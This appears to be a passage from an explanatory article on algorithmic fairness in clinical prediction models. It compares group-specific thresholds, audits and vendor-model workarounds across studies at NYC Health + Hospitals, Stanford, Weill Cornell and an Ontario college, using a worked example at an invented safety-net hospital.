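NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, has tested almost the same change the invented hospital is considering. It is a safety-net system, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) examines two models in its electronic record system, one predicting acute visits for asthma and the other unplanned readmissions, and compares each model's errors across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance.

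### The New York tests

The team measured the gap in miss rates between groups, so their aim was equal opportunity. The gap was largest by race and ethnicity for the asthma model, and by insurance for the readmission model. The team corrected each model for the attribute with the largest gap.

They tried separate thresholds for each group and reject option classification, which changes decisions only near the cut-off. A correction succeeded if it met three conditions:

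- every group's gap was under 5 percentage points
- accuracy fell by less than 10%
- the alert rate changed by less than 20%

Separate thresholds met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not, although Dang and colleagues had ranked it among the better methods. The results may differ because reject option classification offers only two cut-offs, one at each edge of its band, while a city's patients belong to several racial groups and have several kinds of insurance.

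The invented hospital's figures show how much the three conditions leave open:

| Rule | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | Calls | False positive rate, commercial | False positive rate, Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 25 points | 79.5% | 490 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both groups at a true positive rate of 0.80 | 0 | 73.6% | 708 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Equal true positive rates, calls held at 490 | 0 | 80.1% | 490 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

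The equal-opportunity rule computed earlier fails the New York test because the nurse would make 44% more calls. Keeping her calls at 490 would pass the test, although each group's total number of calls would change by more than 30%. The true positive rate for the commercial group would also fall to 0.65, which the conditions allow.

The accuracy condition is a weak constraint when the outcome is uncommon. Phoning nobody would close the gap and raise accuracy to 85%, and only the limit on alerts rules out that option.

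The New York team tried to equalise one error rate, whereas equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates. Their conditions cap the total number of alerts but not the gap in false positive rates between groups, so a correction can pass while that gap grows. In the table, Medicaid patients' false positive rate starts 5 points below the commercial group's and ends 10 points above it. That gap is tolerable when the intervention is a phone call, but a hospital that uses the same conditions for a more burdensome intervention should also limit each group's false positives.

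HIMSS, a health information technology association, included what is evidently the same project in its March 2026 conference. According to HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), the models were commercial products, and the team found the documentation of existing open-source fairness tools sparse and outdated. They wrote their own code in R, a statistical programming language, and released it with a playbook for other health systems with limited resources. HIMSS reports that bias fell while accuracy and alert rates were maintained. A team can calculate all three from past records. HIMSS does not mention staff using the new thresholds in care, or any effect on asthma visits or readmissions.

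### Heart-failure thresholds by race, sex and age

A team at Stanford set many more thresholds, with a different aim. In *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict whether a patient will develop heart failure within five years. The network uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The retrospective study used ECGs from 290,252 patients between 2008 and 2018.

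Overall, the model ranked patients about equally well in the four largest racial and ethnic groups, with areas under the curve between 0.77 and 0.79. But among patients under 40, the area was 0.69 for Black patients and at least 0.80 for the other groups. The team tried training on equal numbers from each group, training a separate model for each group, and adding race, sex and age as inputs. Adding those inputs narrowed the gap among young patients, but partly by making the model worse for the other groups.

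They then chose a threshold for each of 32 combinations of race, sex and age. The shared threshold was 0.20, and the new ones ran from 0.10 for Black and Hispanic men over 80 to 0.30 for Asian men under 40. The team picked each threshold to maximise the F1-score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (patients flagged + patients with the outcome)

Flagging another patient with risk p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, maximizing F1 therefore sets a low threshold for a group in which the model has a low F1, regardless of how much harm a false alarm does.

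The largest improvement in F1, 11 percentage points, was among Black women under 40. A threshold of 0.15 raised their true positive rate by 21 points. But only 61 of the 713 women in this group developed heart failure, so the change amounts to about 13 more cases caught. The numbers are much larger in some groups that lost:

| Group | New threshold | Patients who developed heart failure | Change in true positive rate | Approximate change in cases caught |
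|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women under 40 | 0.15 | 61 | +21 points | +13 |
| Black men over 80 | 0.10 | 48 | +27 points | +13 |
| Hispanic men aged 40–60 | 0.15 | 680 | +16 points | +109 |
| White women over 80 | 0.15 | 2,214 | +11 points | +244 |
| White women aged 60–80 | 0.25 | 3,113 | −12 points | −374 |
| White men aged 60–80 | 0.25 | 4,940 | −11 points | −543 |

The true positive rate rose in 13 of the 32 groups, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 10. Across all groups, the new thresholds would catch roughly 780 patients whom the shared threshold missed, but they would also miss roughly 1,300 whom it caught. In exchange, flags would be correct more often in the groups with higher thresholds. Among White men aged 60 to 80, the gain in F1 was too small to show at two decimal places, yet the model would miss another 11% of those who developed heart failure.

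Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that catching cases may matter more than avoiding false alarms, and they advise users to choose their own weights for the two. A hospital should choose its weights before copying any of these thresholds. The team also appears to have chosen and evaluated the thresholds on the same recordings, which would make the gains look larger than they would be for new patients, especially in groups with about 50 cases. No doctor used the thresholds, so the study could not measure their effect on patients' health.

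### Hospitals that audited and kept one threshold

In most hospital reports, teams only audit a model or choose a remedy other than group-specific thresholds. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and Crase used past records at UC Davis Health to audit a population-health model and found that it ranked patients more accurately in some demographic groups than in others.

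A team at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York went further in preparing a model for use. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, run at childbirth, that estimates a patient's risk of postpartum depression. Clinicians would offer flagged patients education, a social-work referral or lifestyle counselling. The team tested the model on past records, partly to see how many patients each threshold would flag for staff. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 13% of 8,007 deliveries in 2019 and 18% of 9,623 in 2020. Lowering it to 0.2 would have added about 480 patients each year.

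The health system's review committee, which included informatics and legal experts, questioned the model's use of race. The software would show clinicians the main predictors behind each flag, and the committee doubted that clinicians would know how to interpret or act on race. Liu and colleagues removed race and retrained the model, which lowered the overall true positive rate only from 0.95 to 0.94 in the 2019 data. Versions that used reweighing lowered the rate to about 0.7, so the team rejected them. Every version the team compared applied the same threshold to all patients. At a threshold of 0.3, the gap in true positive rates between white and non-white patients in 2019 was 5.6 points with the original model and 4.5 with the retrained one, both within the team's limit of 10 points.

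That gap covers only patients whom doctors had diagnosed with depression. In 2019, non-white patients at this medical centre were less than half as likely as white patients to have a recorded diagnosis, while the rates in a wider research network were almost equal. If doctors at the centre were overlooking depression in non-white patients, neither the retrained model nor separate thresholds would correct for it.

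Whether a hospital needs a correction can depend on the tolerance it chooses. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* describes a pre-deployment audit of a model for patients with solid tumours. The team accepted any ratio of two groups' rates between 0.80 and 1.25. True positive rates of 0.80 and 0.66 would pass, because their ratio is about 0.83, but the 14-point gap would fail at both New York hospitals. The cancer team prioritized equal opportunity over equalized odds because a flag leads only to a conversation about the patient's goals of care, which is unlikely to harm someone at low risk.

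A gap between groups can be large without being statistically significant, but some teams treat such a gap as absent. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts sudden deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model detected 83% of events among white patients and 57% among Black patients, and the report calls it fair because the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). But the 95% interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with anything from near-equality to a very large gap. The hospital needs data on more events to tell whether the model is fair.

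Other teams have proposed or tried separate thresholds without putting them into care. In a Jordanian study of cardiovascular risk, *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, a single threshold gave a true positive rate of 0.76 for women and 0.90 for men, and a false positive rate of 0.20 for women and 0.51 for men. The study suggests thresholds by sex but does not apply them. Raising the threshold for men would prevent many false positives, but the model ranks men less accurately than women, so it probably could not match the women's results on both rates. Horsfall and colleagues cite a team that tried race-specific thresholds, and then recalibration by race, on a model that detects opioid misuse. The two corrections only partly closed the racial gap in missed cases.

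### Where the threshold sits and who sees it

Reports from hospitals give few details about installing thresholds, but the invented hospital's workflow shows the main decisions. The vendor's software writes each patient's score into the record, and a rule in the record system adds anyone with a score of 0.20 or more to the nurse's list. If that rule can use insurance type, staff can add the Medicaid threshold to it. If it accepts only one threshold, the hospital can export the scores every night, apply the thresholds in its own code and send back a list, but somebody then has to maintain that link and notice when it fails.

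Adding 0.08 to every Medicaid patient's score and keeping the shared threshold of 0.20 would have the same effect as a separate Medicaid threshold of 0.12. This is risky because other staff may use the same scores. A doctor who reads 0.20 as a 20% risk, or a planner who uses the scores to predict demand for beds, would unknowingly be using altered numbers.

The nurse will notice if a Medicaid patient with a score of 0.14 is on her list and a commercial patient with 0.18 is not. Unless she knows about the two thresholds, she may assume the list is wrong and fix it by hand. The hospital should explain that the score understates Medicaid patients' risk and let her add anyone she is worried about. The cancer team likewise let clinicians start a conversation with any patient, flagged or not.

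When time is short, the order of the list matters as much as the thresholds. At 15 minutes per call, the 218 extra calls under the equal-opportunity rule would take about 55 hours. If the nurse lacks those hours and the software sorts patients by score, the Medicaid patients added by the lower threshold will be at the bottom, and she will run out of time before reaching them. The audit would show parity in flags, but the calls would go to the same people as before. The hospital can instead sort by recalibrated risk, or set the number of calls first and then compute thresholds to match.

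Staff will also need a written record of each rule. It should include:

- the dates of the data and the exact definition of each group
- the number of patients with the outcome in each group
- both error rates for each group, before and after the change
- the total number of alerts, and who answers them
- who approved the rule, and which threshold replaces it if it fails

When staff write down the acceptable gap before calculating the results, as the cancer team did, they can't choose a tolerance that their model happens to meet. A review can also change what a hospital looks for. After the postpartum-depression project, the committee decided to give more weight to differences in performance, flag rates and error rates, and less to whether a model includes race as a variable.

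### Working around a vendor's model

The most detailed test of what an institution can do with a model it cannot change comes from a college rather than a hospital. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a public college in Ontario that uses a commercial platform to predict which new students will complete their programmes. Advisers contact those at risk. The college could see the predictions but knew little about how the platform produced them.

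The team could not experiment on the working system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records. They then tested six ways of adjusting its output, without changing the model, on 42,138 records they had held back. The replica's error rates may differ from the real system's, but the mistakes the team found could happen wherever staff apply a fairness tool without checking its assumptions.

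One mistake was that the team's version of reject option classification treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The correction widened the gap by changing these figures to 92.1% and 71.3%. When the team set the method to favour domestic students instead, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students that the system missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

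A safety-net hospital could make the same mistake. If most of its patients were on Medicaid, a tool with this default would treat the commercially insured minority as disadvantaged and lower the threshold for them.

Another method nearly eliminated a small gap between women and men in how often the model recognised students who would succeed, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women whom the system failed to flag rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and for men it rose from 40.6% to 73.4%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for this kind of result, in which the reported measure improves while people face the same errors or worse ones. A hospital would have the same problem if it reported equal false positive rates while the nurse missed more of the patients who return.

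A third method brought the groups' flag rates close together by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The original thresholds flagged 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, which the team considered a realistic workload for advisers. Limits on advisers' workload, like the New York limit on alerts, can rule out a correction that looks good on error rates alone.

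Some published methods could not be used. The team dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups and would have taken months of computing time even to compare domestic and international students.

McConvey and colleagues recommend dealing with these problems in the contract. It would require vendors to disclose their training data and choice of inputs, submit to regular audits, and accept penalties when gaps exceed an agreed limit. It would also give the institution the right to have the model retrained when the institution's circumstances change. A hospital that wants to set its own thresholds should also ask for scores, not only flags, along with permission to apply a different threshold to each group and notice before the vendor updates the model.

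### Evidence from live use

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured patients' health after a hospital put group-specific thresholds into routine care. The closest evidence comes from live programmes that combined a prediction model with other changes. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) compared trends in a safety-net health system before and after it introduced a systemwide programme, using data from October 2015 to January 2023. The health system met its readmission targets and kept the funding that depended on them, and both clinical and equity outcomes improved.

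Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025) appears to describe the same programme, at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. Staff used the model to identify high-risk heart-failure patients, then gave them priority for referrals and reached out to them in the community. According to the article, the outreach and referrals played an important part in preventing readmissions. The programme shows that a safety-net hospital can act on risk scores and narrow disparities, but it does not show how much separate thresholds would add.

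Measuring that addition is difficult because a new threshold changes care for only a few patients. Suppose, as before, that the nurse's calls prevent a quarter of readmissions among the Medicaid patients she phones. The first cut in the Medicaid threshold adds 160 calls per 1,000 discharges and reaches 40 patients who would otherwise return, so it prevents about 10 readmissions. The Medicaid readmission rate falls from about 17.3% to 16.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d around an average rate r, a trial needs about

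15.7 × r × (1 − r) / d²

patients in each arm. For a drop of one percentage point, that is about 22,000 Medicaid discharges under each threshold, far more than the invented hospital has.

A trial could be much smaller if it included only patients whose scores fall between the old threshold and the new one, since nobody else's care changes. The hospital would phone a random half of them. Without a call, 25% return, and with one, 18.75% would. Detecting that difference takes about 690 patients in each arm, drawn from some 8,600 Medicaid discharges. Several hospitals using the same model could enrol them together. If a hospital also raises the commercial threshold to keep the number of calls fixed, the trial has to include the commercial patients who would lose their calls, because they may do worse while the Medicaid patients benefit.
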